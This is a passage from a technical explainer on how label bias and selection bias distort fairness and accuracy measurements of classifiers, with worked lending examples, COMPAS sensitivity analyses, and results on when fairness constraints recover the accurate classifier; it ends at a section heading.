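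Tips can produce label bias as well, if someone treats a suspicion as a finding. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2023), the Dutch data protection authority, quotes an employee of the tax administration who said that staff disbelieved nine tips in ten, which is one person's impression and not a measured error rate. Staff registered the tips anyway, without judging whether they were correct. Nobody entered the results of later investigations in FSV, so a suspicion stayed on file even if an investigation had disproved it. A model trained on such entries could reproduce both the choice of whom to report and the mistakes in the reports.

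The same two concerns apply to Amsterdam's model for screening welfare applications. The city trained it on past investigations, so the people in the training data differed from applicants in general. Lighthouse Reports adds that caseworkers may have been more likely to wrongly label a non-Dutch person as worth investigating.

### Three assumptions about the true labels

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) separates the qualities that a decision-maker cares about (the construct space) from the measurements (the observed space). A college might care about grit, for example, but see only the answers to a survey about it. The paper describes two "worldviews" about how these spaces relate, which Yeom and Tschantz turn into simple statements about labels.

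One possible assumption is that recorded differences between groups are real, a view Friedler and colleagues call "what you see is what you get". In Yeom and Tschantz's version, the true label equals the recorded one. The assumption is most reasonable when the outcome itself is easy to observe and the data cover everyone. Yeom and Tschantz give physical strength in men and women as an example of a difference that is plainly real. The assumption is harder to defend in college admissions. Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that verbal questions on the SAT, an American admissions test, function differently for African-American students, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of their ability.

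**Base rates are truly equal.** Rateike and colleagues take it as self-evident that students in different social groups have the same distribution of potential, and they attribute differences in university grades to discrimination. They accept that the assumption may fail for other labels. Whether it is plausible depends largely on what the label stands for and at what age. Friedler and colleagues describe admissions policies that include selecting students by their achievement when they apply and selecting them by their potential at birth. Equal base rates are easier to believe for potential at birth, because unequal schooling has not yet had any effect.

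Friedler and colleagues also allow a second reading, in which the groups may differ but a decision-maker should treat them as equal because the differences come from circumstances outside people's control. This is a moral position, so data can't refute it. But a classifier built on it predicts how people would have done in fairer circumstances, so a college that wants to know who will need extra teaching still has to predict how students will do in their actual circumstances.

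**Labels are equal given the features.** The equal-treatment assumption suits cases in which the features contain everything relevant, so that group membership adds nothing to the prediction. But the features may be biased too. *ProbLog4Fairness* gives the example of measuring job stability by days worked in the past three years, which puts women who took maternity leave at a disadvantage. A woman and a man with the same number of days may then differ in true stability, and the assumption fails for the recorded feature even if it holds for stability itself.

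*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a statistical test of whether a ranking still depends on the group after accounting for the observed features. A similar test on recorded labels could detect unequal treatment in the records but could not check the equal-treatment assumption, which concerns the true labels.

The phrase "we're all equal" refers to a different assumption in each of these works, which has caused some confusion. Friedler and colleagues use it to mean that the groups have almost the same distribution of the relevant qualities. Yeom and Tschantz use it for the equal-base-rates assumption. Favier and colleagues use it for the equal-treatment assumption and call equal base rates "statistical parity". A result about "we're all equal" from one paper may therefore be false under another paper's definition.

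Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either of their two worldviews holds exactly in practice. They propose a compromise in which the true gap is α times the recorded gap, with α between 0 and 1. For the loan applicants' recorded gap of 0.2, α = 0 means equal base rates and α = 0.5 means a true gap of 0.1. They suggest settling α through social research and public dialogue. But no α in this range fits a case where the records hide some or all of the true gap. If the true base rates are 0.5 and 0.3 and the recorded ones are both 0.3, the recorded gap is 0, so no value of α gives the true gap of 0.2.

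*The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticises Friedler and colleagues for defining structural bias and non-discrimination in terms of a space that nobody can observe. But some assumptions about that space can be partly checked, because they rule out certain datasets when combined with a model of the bias.

### Checking an assumption against the data

Favier and colleagues derive such checks for equal base rates and equal treatment, each under label bias and under selection bias. They illustrate them with two invented datasets, which give these counts of positive recorded labels:

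| | Dataset 1, men | Dataset 1, women | Dataset 2, men | Dataset 2, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Master's degree | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 | 20 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| All | 45 of 63 | 10 of 37 | 50 of 90 | 40 of 90 |

**Equal base rates with label bias.** Assume that true positives are more likely than true negatives to get a positive recorded label. Every recorded probability in a group then lies between v and 1 − u. Let m be the lowest recorded probability in the group and M the highest, so that v is at most m and 1 − u is at least M. Putting these limits into the formula for the recorded base rate p̃ gives a range for the true one:

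1 − (1 − p̃)/(1 − m) ≤ p ≤ p̃/M

If the true base rates are equal, the two groups' ranges must overlap.

In Dataset 1, no man with a bachelor's degree has a positive label and every man with a doctorate has one. This makes m = 0 and M = 1, so the men's labels contain no errors and their true base rate is exactly 45/63, or about 0.71. For women m is also 0, but M is only 2/3, so up to a third of the truly positive women may have negative labels. The women's true base rate therefore lies between 10/37 and 15/37, or about 0.27 to 0.41. The men's rate is outside this range, so label bias acting on equal base rates cannot have produced this dataset.

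In Dataset 2, the possible base rates range from 1/3 to 5/6 for men and from 1/6 to 2/3 for women, so the two groups could share any base rate between 1/3 and 2/3.

The more strongly the features predict the recorded label, the narrower the range of possible true base rates. If some loan applicants in Group B had a 0.9 probability of being recorded as positive, the group's true base rate could be at most 0.3/0.9, or one third, and label bias could not explain the whole gap between 0.5 and 0.3.

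The conclusion about Dataset 1 assumes that qualified people are more likely than unqualified people to get a positive label. Without that assumption, a base rate of 5/7 would also fit the women, if every qualified woman were labelled negative and 95% of unqualified women were labelled positive. The calculation also treats the shares in the table as exact probabilities. There are only ten men with bachelor's degrees and nine women with doctorates, so allowing for sampling error would widen the ranges considerably.

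**Equal base rates with selection bias.** This combination fits any dataset in which both labels occur in both groups. The constant k₁/k₀ can take any positive value in each group, so some choice of constants always turns equal true base rates into the recorded ones. In Dataset 1, if men were sampled without bias, women with positive labels would have to enter the sample at about 15% of the rate of women with negative labels. Such a large difference may be implausible, but nothing in the data rules it out.

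**Equal treatment with label bias.** Under this assumption, men and women with the same degree have the same true probability of being qualified. Each group's recorded probability is a linear function of that true probability, so the two recorded probabilities must be linearly related. Dataset 1 passes this check because the women's recorded probability is two thirds of the men's at every degree level. Since the men's labels contain no errors, the equal-treatment assumption implies that the records missed a third of the qualified women. The women's true base rate would then be 15/37, and label bias would account for about 30% of the recorded gap. In Dataset 2, the recorded probability is higher for men than for women at the master's level but equal at the other two levels. No straight line fits all three levels, so Dataset 2 fails the check.

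**Equal treatment with selection bias.** Here the women's odds must be the same multiple of the men's odds for every degree. Neither dataset meets this condition. In Dataset 1, for example, the odds for a master's degree are 3 for men and 1 for women, but the odds for a doctorate are infinite for men and 2 for women.

| True labels | Bias | Requirement | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
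| Equal base rates | Label | Ranges overlap | fails | passes |
| Equal base rates | Selection | None | passes | passes |
| Equal treatment | Label | Linear probabilities | passes | fails |
| Equal treatment | Selection | Proportional odds | fails | fails |

Favier and colleagues suggest applying the last two checks to a real dataset by training a model that outputs probabilities, then switching each person's group while keeping the other features fixed. A high linear correlation between the original and switched scores would suggest equal treatment with label bias, while a high correlation between the odds would suggest equal treatment with selection bias. Jiang and Nachum's model weakens the second inference, because a biased labeller can also produce proportional odds. The linear check also needs at least three different sets of features, because a straight line fits any two points.

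All these checks work only if the bias doesn't depend on the other features. If a loan officer distrusted only some neighbourhoods in Group B, the error rates would vary with the address. If error rates can vary freely with the features, any recorded probabilities are compatible with any true ones.

### Why several histories fit the same data

A dataset that passes a check seldom reveals how much bias there was. Label bias alone involves two unknown error rates per group, in addition to the true base rates, and the records supply only one recorded base rate per group and some limits. Dataset 2, with recorded base rates of 5/9 for men and 4/9 for women, could have any of these histories:

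| Explanation | True base rates, men / women | What happened to the data |
|---|---|---|
| The records are accurate | 5/9 / 4/9 | nothing |
| Labellers undervalued women | 5/9 / 5/9 | 20% of women's positives got a negative label |
| Labellers favoured men | 4/9 / 4/9 | 20% of men's negatives got a positive label |
| Labellers did some of both | 1/2 / 1/2 | a ninth of men's negatives and a ninth of women's positives got the wrong label |
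| Qualified women are missing | 5/9 / 5/9 | women's positives entered at 64% of the rate of women's negatives |

All five histories produce the same proportions as the dataset, so more data of the same kind would make estimates of the recorded probabilities more precise but wouldn't show which history is correct. The choice between them still matters because each implies different true probabilities, and so different thresholds for the most accurate decisions.

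A more flexible model does not solve the problem either. *ProbLog4Fairness* describes a method that builds assumed label error rates into the training of a neural network. If the network learns these rates along with the classifier, several solutions fit the data equally well, and some may be biased. The method therefore takes the rates from domain knowledge or from a small sample with both biased and unbiased labels.

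### Evidence from outside the dataset

The most direct evidence of biased labelling is a sample of people with both the recorded label and the true one. The lender could investigate a random 100 of the 700 people in Group B whom its records list as not creditworthy. If the invented history is right, about 29 of them will be creditworthy, and if the records are accurate, none will. A similar check of people listed as creditworthy would measure the opposite error. These checks work only if the investigators judge the cases better than the original labellers did and do not share their bias.

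Even an unlabelled sample of the population can help detect selection bias. Selection bias makes the mix of features within each group differ from the population's whenever the features predict the label, whereas label bias leaves the mix unchanged. If qualified women are missing from Dataset 2, about 37% of the women in the population it came from have a doctorate, compared with 33% in the data. Detecting such a small difference takes a large sample, and a difference could also arise if people's chance of entering the data depended on their degree and not on their label.

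When past decisions determined who has a label, the decision-maker can collect missing labels by approving some applicants at random. Rateike and colleagues build on earlier work showing that learning the best policy from such data requires giving every applicant some chance of approval. Random approval removes the selection bias, but the label may still be a biased proxy. For example, a university that admitted students by lottery would learn the grades of all kinds of applicants, but it still wouldn't know whether the grading was fair.

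Knowing how the records were made can also rule out some histories. The Dutch register had no step for confirming tips, so it would be unreasonable to assume that v was zero. For arrests, a survey of offending that does not rely on police records could help estimate u in each group, if people in both groups answer equally honestly.

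## How fairness and accuracy measurements mislead on biased data

Analysts often have only the recorded labels, so they use them to measure how fair and accurate a classifier is. Some of the resulting figures match those they would get from the true labels, and others are badly wrong. Which ones are wrong depends on the kind of bias in the data.

### One classifier, measured three ways

In the invented population, 500 of the 1,000 loan applicants in each group are truly creditworthy. Suppose a lender's classifier approves 80% of the creditworthy applicants and 20% of the others in both groups. Because the true base rates are equal, the decisions satisfy independence, separation and sufficiency together.

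Suppose we score the same decisions on records that wrongly list 200 of Group B's creditworthy applicants as not creditworthy. If these errors are unrelated to the lender's decisions, the lender approved 240 of the 300 applicants still labeled creditworthy and 260 of the 700 labeled not creditworthy. Of those 260, 160 are actually creditworthy and 100 are not. The false positive rate therefore appears to be 260/700, or 0.37.

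Suppose instead that all labels are correct, but 200 of Group B's creditworthy applicants never enter the dataset. Of the 800 people who remain, 300 have a positive label and 500 have a negative one. The lender approved 240 of those with a positive label and 100 of those with a negative label.

| Group B | True labels, everyone present | 40% of positives relabelled | 40% of positives missing |
|---|---|---|---|
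| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.425 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Group A's figures match the first column in all three cases, so every change in Group B's figures looks like a difference between the groups.

The relabelled figures match those the lender got earlier by equalising selection rates while keeping a true positive rate of 0.8. At that point, they seemed to show what the lender had to give up to achieve independence. If the records are wrong in the way assumed here, that classifier treats both groups identically by every criterion.

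### Which criteria survive which bias

The next table shows what an analyst would measure on the biased data for a classifier that meets all the criteria on the true labels. It adds a third kind of bias, in which the records wrongly list some of Group A's negatives as positive.

| Criterion | Group B's positives relabelled | Group A's negatives relabelled | Group B's positives missing |
|---|---|---|---|
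| Independence | met | met | violated |
| Equal opportunity | met | violated | met |
| Equal false positive rates | violated | met | met |
| Separation | violated | violated | met |
| Predictive parity | violated | violated | violated |

Mislabelling people does not change the decisions about them, so it cannot affect selection rates. If the only errors record positives as negatives, the remaining recorded positives are a random sample of the true ones, so the true positive rate stays the same. The recorded negatives then include some true positives, which distorts the false positive rate. If the only errors record negatives as positives, the false positive rate stays the same and the errors distort the true positive rate instead. Missing people change the proportions of positives and negatives but not the rates within each label. Predictive value depends on those proportions, so both kinds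 of labelling error and missing people change it.

The incompatibility theorems explain why no column shows every criterion as met. Each of these biases makes the groups' recorded base rates differ even though their true base rates are equal. An informative classifier must then violate either independence or separation on the recorded data, and the type of bias determines which.

These results assume that the errors and omissions depend only on a person's group and true label, not on their features. Otherwise, the true positive rate is no longer reliable under relabelling. If the 200 mislabelled applicants in Group B included all 100 creditworthy people whom the lender rejected, the recorded true positive rate would be 1.00. If the lender had approved all 200 mislabelled applicants, it would be 0.67. Only the selection rate would stay at 0.50 in both cases.

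The assumption that errors are unrelated to the features can sometimes be checked. If it holds, a classifier that approves 80% of Group B's recorded positives also approves about 80% of the 200 mislabelled ones, so its recorded false positive rate must be at least 160/700, or about 0.23. A recorded true positive rate of 0.8 with a false positive rate of 0.2 in Group B would therefore be evidence that either the records contain fewer errors or the features help to predict them.

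### Accuracy on the wrong label

Accuracy can mislead even when the classifier is perfect. Suppose a lender predicts every true label correctly and approves 500 people in each group. On the relabelled data, it appears to make no mistakes in Group A and 200 in Group B, an apparent error rate of 20% for Group B.

Under independence, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the base-rate gap, which is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 in the recorded labels. The perfect lender meets this bound exactly. All 200 of its apparent errors are errors in the records, but an analyst who trusted the records would conclude that the lender had made them and had found the best possible compromise. A perfect classifier also meets the bound for any other true base rate p that the groups share. If a fraction u of Group B's positives are recorded as negatives, the recorded gap and the classifier's apparent error rate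 in Group B both equal u · p.

A classifier that matched every recorded label would have perfect recorded accuracy but would wrongly reject 200 creditworthy people in Group B. Ranking the two classifiers by recorded accuracy would place it above the better one.

If people are missing from the dataset instead of mislabelled, the perfect classifier is still 100% accurate but appears to violate independence, because it selects 50% of Group A and 37.5% of the Group B members in the dataset.

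### When the fair model shows a disparity

This apparent disparity follows from the mixture formula for selection rates. If p is a group's true base rate and p̃ its base rate in the dataset, selection bias changes the measured selection rate by

(p̃ − p) · (TPR − FPR)

For the lender with rates of 0.8 and 0.2, the change is −0.125 × 0.6 = −0.075, which lowers 0.50 to 0.425. The false disparity grows as the classifier becomes more accurate.

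Favier and colleagues prove a corresponding result for scores, using the model that gives each person their true probability r of a positive label. If a group's positives are less likely than its negatives to enter the dataset, the average of r over the group's members in the dataset is below the group's true base rate, and if they are more likely to enter, it is above. The only exception is a group in which the features carry no information about the label.

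To see why, let κ be the ratio of the two chances of entering, k₁/k₀, and t the probability of a positive label in the biased data. Solving the odds formula for the true probability gives

r = t / (κ + (1 − κ) · t)

When κ is below 1, this curve is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average of r is at most the curve's value at the average of t. The average of t is the dataset's base rate, and the curve's value there is the true base rate.

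For example, suppose half the people in each loan group have a 0.9 probability of being creditworthy and the other half have a 0.1 probability. If Group B has 1,000 people and the dataset omits 40% of its creditworthy members, 320 people remain from the stronger half and 480 from the weaker half. Their true probabilities average 0.42, compared with 0.50 in Group A.

A second theorem applies when the true base rates are equal and selection bias underrepresents one group's positives but not the other's. The fair model's disparity on the biased data then does not shrink to zero as the dataset grows.

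Removing this disparity makes the model unfair. Suppose the lender treats the groups equally by approving only the stronger half of each group's actual applicants. In the dataset, it selects 50% of Group A and 40% of Group B. It could equalise these rates by also approving a sixth of Group B's weaker half, but it would then approve 58% of Group B's actual applicants and 50% of Group A's, and its error rate in Group B would rise from 10% to 17%.

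Favier and colleagues conclude that any method that minimises disparity in a model's output on such data will overshoot in this way. Label bias does not cause this problem, because it leaves the mix of features in each group unchanged. Selection rates can be measured without labels, so the lender could avoid the mistake by measuring them on an unlabelled random sample of real applicants.

### Constraints learned from biased data

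So far, the classifier was fair but the data made it look unfair. A lender usually has the opposite problem, because it imposes a fairness constraint on biased data and needs to know whether the constraint also holds for the true labels. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, study a firm that accepts everyone whose score exceeds a threshold. The firm sets each group's threshold to maximise its expected profit under one fairness constraint.

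If the records list some of the disadvantaged group's qualified members as unqualified, independence and equal opportunity still hold on the true labels, but equal false positive rates do not. If the records list some of the advantaged group's unqualified members as qualified, independence and equal false positive rates still hold, but equal opportunity generally fails. This matches the table above, because when the bias does not change a rate, that rate is equal across groups on the recorded labels exactly when it is equal on the true labels.

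Meeting the constraint does not undo the harm. When the records undervalue the disadvantaged group, Liao and Naghizadeh prove that the thresholds rise for both groups under each of the three constraints. Under independence, the firm still selects both groups at the same rate, but that rate is lower than it would be with correct labels. Without a constraint, the bias would raise only the disadvantaged group's threshold. Liao and Naghizadeh see this as an incentive to correct the data, since a firm that must satisfy a constraint loses business in both groups when one group's data are wrong.

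The features can also contain errors, as when a dataset understates one group's credit scores. Equal opportunity still holds if the errors leave the score distribution of qualified people unchanged, and equal false positive rates still hold if they leave the distribution for unqualified people unchanged. If the data understate everyone's scores in the disadvantaged group, both constraints fail, and so does independence, even though it is robust to both kinds of label error.

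Liao and Naghizadeh tested the predictions by learning decision rules from biased data and applying them to the original data, which they treated as correct:

- **Credit scores.** They used FICO scores and repayment rates for Black and white borrowers, and lowered the recorded repayment rates of Black borrowers. Violations of independence and equal opportunity stayed small. The gap in false positive rates grew from under 0.01 to about 0.04. Without a constraint, even fairly low levels of bias led the lender to reject every Black applicant, because no recorded repayment rate reached its threshold any longer.
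- **Adult and German credit.** They flipped labels by sex in the Adult income data and by age in a German dataset of loan applicants. The results matched the theory with one exception. In the German data, equal opportunity survived when they relabelled unqualified older applicants as qualified. There were few such applicants, and the true positive rates were already 0.92 and 0.85, which left little room for change.
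- **Mismeasured scores.** In simulated data, they lowered the average score of the disadvantaged group's qualified members. Equal false positive rates survived, while independence and equal opportunity failed.

### Flipped labels in eight comparisons

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, measured these effects in ordinary models without a fairness constraint. They injected label bias into five tabular datasets and two sets of medical images by changing a share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training and validation data, but not in the test data. They call this share the flip factor, and it corresponds to u in the label-bias model.

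The table gives the gap in true positive rates between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups on the unaltered test data. The last column measures how well the other features predict group membership, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tabular results are for logistic regression.

| Data and groups | No flips | 20% flipped | 80% flipped | All flipped | Group predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
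| Adult, sex | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime rates of communities, race | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Employment (US census survey), race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| German credit, age | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
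| Skin images, skin tone | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

The gap grew most in datasets whose features predicted the group almost perfectly. There, a model can learn to give negative predictions to only one group. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the features most strongly correlated with the group, the same flips had a smaller effect.

The COMPAS row is misleading on its own. The gap in true positive rates barely changed because the model became much worse for both groups. A positive label here means no new offence. With all the labels flipped, the true positive rate fell from 0.85 to 0.22 for white defendants and from 0.68 to 0.07 for Black defendants. The gap in selection rates also fell, from 0.26 to 0.12. A support vector classifier, another common type of model, predicted a new offence for every defendant, which reduced both gaps to zero.

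Leaving people out of the training data regardless of their labels had much less effect. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the disadvantaged group entirely, the gap rose from 0.08 to 0.21 for sex in the Adult data and from 0.01 to 0.06 for the X-rays. The gap changed little in most other cases, and it fell from 0.36 to 0.29 for marital status.

They also suggest that when 20% of the labels are wrong, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of training. The gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight comparisons. But in five of those six, the difference was no larger than its standard deviation, so only the result for marital status gives the claim much support.

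Ceccon and colleagues warn that label bias is likely to go unnoticed when the test data share it, but this depends on the measure. Random flips of this kind leave the true positive rate unchanged on average, so the gaps in the table would still be visible on flipped test data as long as some positives remained. Accuracy, however, would hide the problem. In the Adult data, 11.4% of women have a positive label, and flipping 80% of those labels leaves 2.3%. A model that predicted a negative label for every woman would then appear 97.7% accurate for women, although its true accuracy would be 88.6%.

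To help detect bias in data without clean labels, Ceccon and colleagues propose a "data bias profile" with three measurements: the difference in group sizes, how well the features predict the group, and how much better a model separates positives from negatives in one group than in the other. The last measurement rose with label bias in nearly every dataset, though barely on COMPAS. It would also be high if one group were simply harder to predict.

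Outside the random-flip model, a gap measured on biased labels can shrink while the true gap grows. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, trained models to outline regions in photographs of faces. They shrank the labelled outlines for some of the women and left those for men unchanged. They scored predictions by the overlap between predicted and labelled regions, as a share of their combined area. When the share of altered labels for women rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between men and women fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points on the biased labels but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 on the correct ones. Parikh and colleagues call this the biased ruler effect. A likely reason is that the model learned to reproduce the faulty outlines, so its predictions agreed better with the faulty labels.

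### How little label error can overturn an audit

Unlike experimenters who inject bias themselves, auditors usually do not know how much bias their data contains, but they can ask how much it would take to change their conclusion. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, developed this kind of sensitivity analysis for criminal risk scores, where the recorded label is a new arrest and the true label is a new offence.

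To keep the analysis simple, they assume that no arrest was mistaken and that the records for Black defendants are complete. Let α be the share of all white defendants who reoffended without a new arrest. Nobody knows how the classifier marked these people, so each measure has a range of possible true values. Writing TP, FP, FN and TN for the shares of white defendants who are recorded true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives, the ranges are

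(FP − α) / (FP + TN − α) ≤ true FPR ≤ FP / (FP + TN − α)

FN / (FN + TP + α) ≤ true FNR ≤ (FN + α) / (FN + TP + α)

TP / (TP + FP) ≤ true PPV ≤ (TP + α) / (TP + FP)

In the COMPAS data, α = 0.12 would make the reoffending rates of Black and white defendants equal. Applying the formulas to ProPublica's counts gives the ranges below. The third column assumes that COMPAS marked recorded and unrecorded reoffenders as higher risk at the same rate.

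| | White, recorded | White, possible range | White, errors unrelated to the mark | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.23 | 0.05 to 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| False negative rate | 0.48 | 0.37 to 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.59 | 0.59 to 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

Some participants in the COMPAS dispute saw the unequal error rates as a by-product of unequal base rates, but both error rates would also have to differ between the groups at this threshold if the true base rates were equal and the records wrong. In the third column, the gap in false positive rates is wider than in the recorded data. Northpointe's defence also fails there, because among defendants marked higher risk, 77% of white defendants and 63% of Black defendants would have reoffended.

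The true gap in false negative rates is smaller than the recorded one only if COMPAS marked more than 52% of the unrecorded white reoffenders as higher risk. The true gap in false positive rates is smaller only if it marked fewer than 23% of them as higher risk. These conditions cannot both be true, so at least one gap must be at least as large as ProPublica measured.

Label errors can overturn findings of calibration even more easily. Fogliato and colleagues applied a common test of whether race still predicts a new arrest once the score is known. COMPAS passed on the recorded labels, but it could fail under some patterns of error at α = 0.04 and under all of them at α = 0.07. In a second test, which compares the groups at each score, 20 unrecorded white reoffenders (under 1% of the white defendants in ProPublica's data) were enough to make COMPAS fail.

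That example is a worst case, since all 20 people would need to have a score of 8, where the groups already differed most. Fogliato and colleagues expect unrecorded reoffenders to be spread across the scores, which would make their bounds too pessimistic. But when they limited unrecorded reoffenders to about a tenth of the number recorded at each score, the figure rose only from 20 to 30. Failing a significance test is a weak standard, because even a trivial difference will fail it in a large enough sample.

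Label error can also account for apparent bias. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from data on people sentenced in Pennsylvania between 2004 and 2006. It overestimated the risk that white offenders would be arrested again. But the score could have been calibrated for reoffending if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders had reoffended without being arrested. These people would make up 6.9% of all white reoffenders. In that case, adjusting the score to match arrests could make it underestimate how many white offenders reoffend.

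Errors of this size are more plausible for some offences than for others. Fogliato and colleagues cite limited evidence that unequal policing is not a major factor in arrests for violent crime. For drug crimes, they cite surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences.

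They also tried to estimate the error rate from the COMPAS data alone. One method, which assumes that some defendants are certain to reoffend, gave an estimate that 12% to 18% of white reoffenders were missing from the records, depending on the model. Another, which assumes that the features determine exactly who reoffends, gave an estimate of about 55%.

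## When a fairness constraint recovers the accurate classifier from biased data

A fairness constraint narrows the choice of classifiers, so it cannot improve the best accuracy achievable on the training data. But if those data are biased, the classifier that fits them best may predict the true labels badly, and a constraint can rule that classifier out. *Recovering from Biased Data* gives conditions under which training on biased data with an equal opportunity constraint yields the classifier that is most accurate on the true distribution.

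### How equal opportunity can undo the bias

In the model of Blum and Stangl, the most accurate classifier selects the same share of each group. Each person's true label differs from this classifier's prediction with the same probability η < 1/2, so the groups have equal true base rates. The data on Group A are accurate. The data on Group B omit some positives at random, record some as negative at random, or do both. The classifier may use group membership because the best rule may differ between groups. If one rule were best for both, it could be learned from Group A's data alone.

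In their illustration, η is 1/3, so two thirds of the people in Group B above the optimal classifier's boundary have a positive label. Suppose only a third of the group's positives enter the data. Of every nine people above the boundary, two positives and three negatives remain, so the share of positives falls from 67% to 40%. Below the boundary, it falls from 33% to 14%. Negatives are the majority on both sides, so unconstrained training rejects everyone in Group B.

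To see what equal opportunity changes, suppose 900 people from each group apply for a loan, and half of them are above the boundary. The dataset contains all 900 applicants from Group A but only 600 from Group B.

| Classifier | True positive rate, A / B | Errors in the data (1,500 people) | Errors in the population (1,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal rule in both groups | 0.67 / 0.67 | 500 | 600 |
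| Optimal rule in A, reject all of B | 0.67 / 0 | 450 | 750 |
| Reject everyone | 0 / 0 | 600 | 900 |
| Approve everyone | 1 / 1 | 900 | 900 |

Without a constraint, the lender picks the second classifier. Equal opportunity rules it out, because a lender that rejects every creditworthy applicant in Group B must do the same in Group A. The data for Group A are accurate, so those rejections would add to the measured error. The best permitted classifier is the optimal rule. The constraint raises the measured error from 30% to 33% but lowers the true error from 42% to 33%.

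### The recovery theorem

Let q be Group A's share of the population, k₁ and k₀ the chances that Group B's positives and negatives enter the data, and u the chance that a positive who enters gets a negative label. With unlimited data, equal opportunity recovers the optimal classifier if

q(1 − 2η) + (1 − q) · ( (1 − η)(1 − 2u)k₁ − ηk₀ ) > 0

q(1 − 2η) + (1 − q) · ( (1 − η)k₀ − η(1 − 2u)k₁ ) > 0

The proof first shows that the optimal classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data, because the bias removes or relabels Group B's positives at the same rate on both sides of the boundary. If a permitted classifier rejects some people above the boundary and approves some below it, the lender can reduce the measured error by reversing both kinds of decision in proportions that keep the true positive rate fixed. The remaining candidates lie on a straight line between the optimal classifier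 and either rejecting or approving everyone. Error changes linearly along each line, so the best candidate is at one end.

The first inequality holds when rejecting everyone would produce more measured errors than the optimal rule, and the second holds when approving everyone would. In each inequality, the first term is the extra error in Group A, and the second term is the change in error in Group B, which can be negative.

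Recovery is easier when Group A is large and the labels are not too noisy. If Group B makes up at most a quarter of the population, both inequalities hold for any η below 1/3, however severe the bias, as long as some positives remain. If Group B makes up a third, they hold for any η below 1/4.

In the illustration, the first inequality fails once Group B exceeds three quarters of the population. If Group B made up 80%, equal opportunity would make the lender reject everyone in both groups, and the true error would be 50%. Without the constraint, the error would be 47%, because the lender would still judge Group A correctly.

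A constraint can therefore do harm even when the true optimum satisfies it. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, prove this for a broad class of constraints on average losses. They also study the constraint that total error rates be equal across groups, in the case where only the group sizes in the data are wrong. Suppose an unconstrained model misclassifies 10% of Group A and 20% of Group B, and the best model with equal error rates misclassifies 16% of each. The constraint then improves overall accuracy only if Group A is less than 40% of the real population.

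### Other constraints and reweighting

Training with a constraint can miss the optimal classifier because that classifier may violate the constraint on the biased data, or because another permitted classifier may have a lower measured error. The next table extends the example with 900 applicants per group and adds a second bias, in which no applicants are missing but the records list 40% of Group B's positives as negative. As under the first bias, 40% of Group B's labels above the boundary are positive. The table shows true error rates, and the lowest possible is 33.3%.

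| Training method | Two thirds of B's positives missing | 40% of B's positives relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| Equal opportunity | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Separation | 33.3% | 35.7% |
| Independence | 34.7% | 33.3% |
| Reweighting | 33.3% | 33.3% |

**Separation** recovers the optimal classifier when positives are missing, under the same inequalities as equal opportunity, because missing positives leave both of that classifier's error rates unchanged. Relabelling raises its measured false positive rate in Group B from 0.33 to 0.43, so the constraint excludes it. The lender then makes worse decisions in Group A to match Group B's measured error rates, rejecting about 10% of the applicants above the boundary and approving 19% of those below it.

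**Independence** instead fails when positives are missing, because the optimal classifier then selects 50% of Group A but only 42% of the Group B members in the data. Here the lender equalises the rates by approving too few people in Group A. If Group A were larger, the lender would approve too many people in Group B.

Blum and Stangl count independence as inadequate against relabelling too, but relabelling does not change selection rates, so the optimal classifier still satisfies the constraint. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give a condition for recovery with independence. If nobody is missing, it reduces to

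1 − 2η > 2(1 − q)(1 − η)u

which is also the condition for equal opportunity. They state a version for missing people as well, but it cannot be enough if Group B's positives and negatives enter the data at different rates, because the optimal classifier then violates independence there.

**Reweighting** gives Group B's positives more weight in training until the group's odds of a positive label match Group A's. It recovers the optimal classifier under either bias alone but can fail when both occur. Suppose labels are perfectly predictable and 300 of 1,200 people in Group B are positive. In the data, 150 of these are labelled negative, and two thirds of the 900 true negatives are missing. That leaves 150 recorded positives among 600 people, so the base rate is 25%, the same as the true rate. Reweighting therefore changes nothing, even though half of the true positives are labelled negative.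 If any more were mislabelled, the trained classifier would reject the whole group. Equal opportunity still recovers the optimal classifier.

### How much depends on uniform noise

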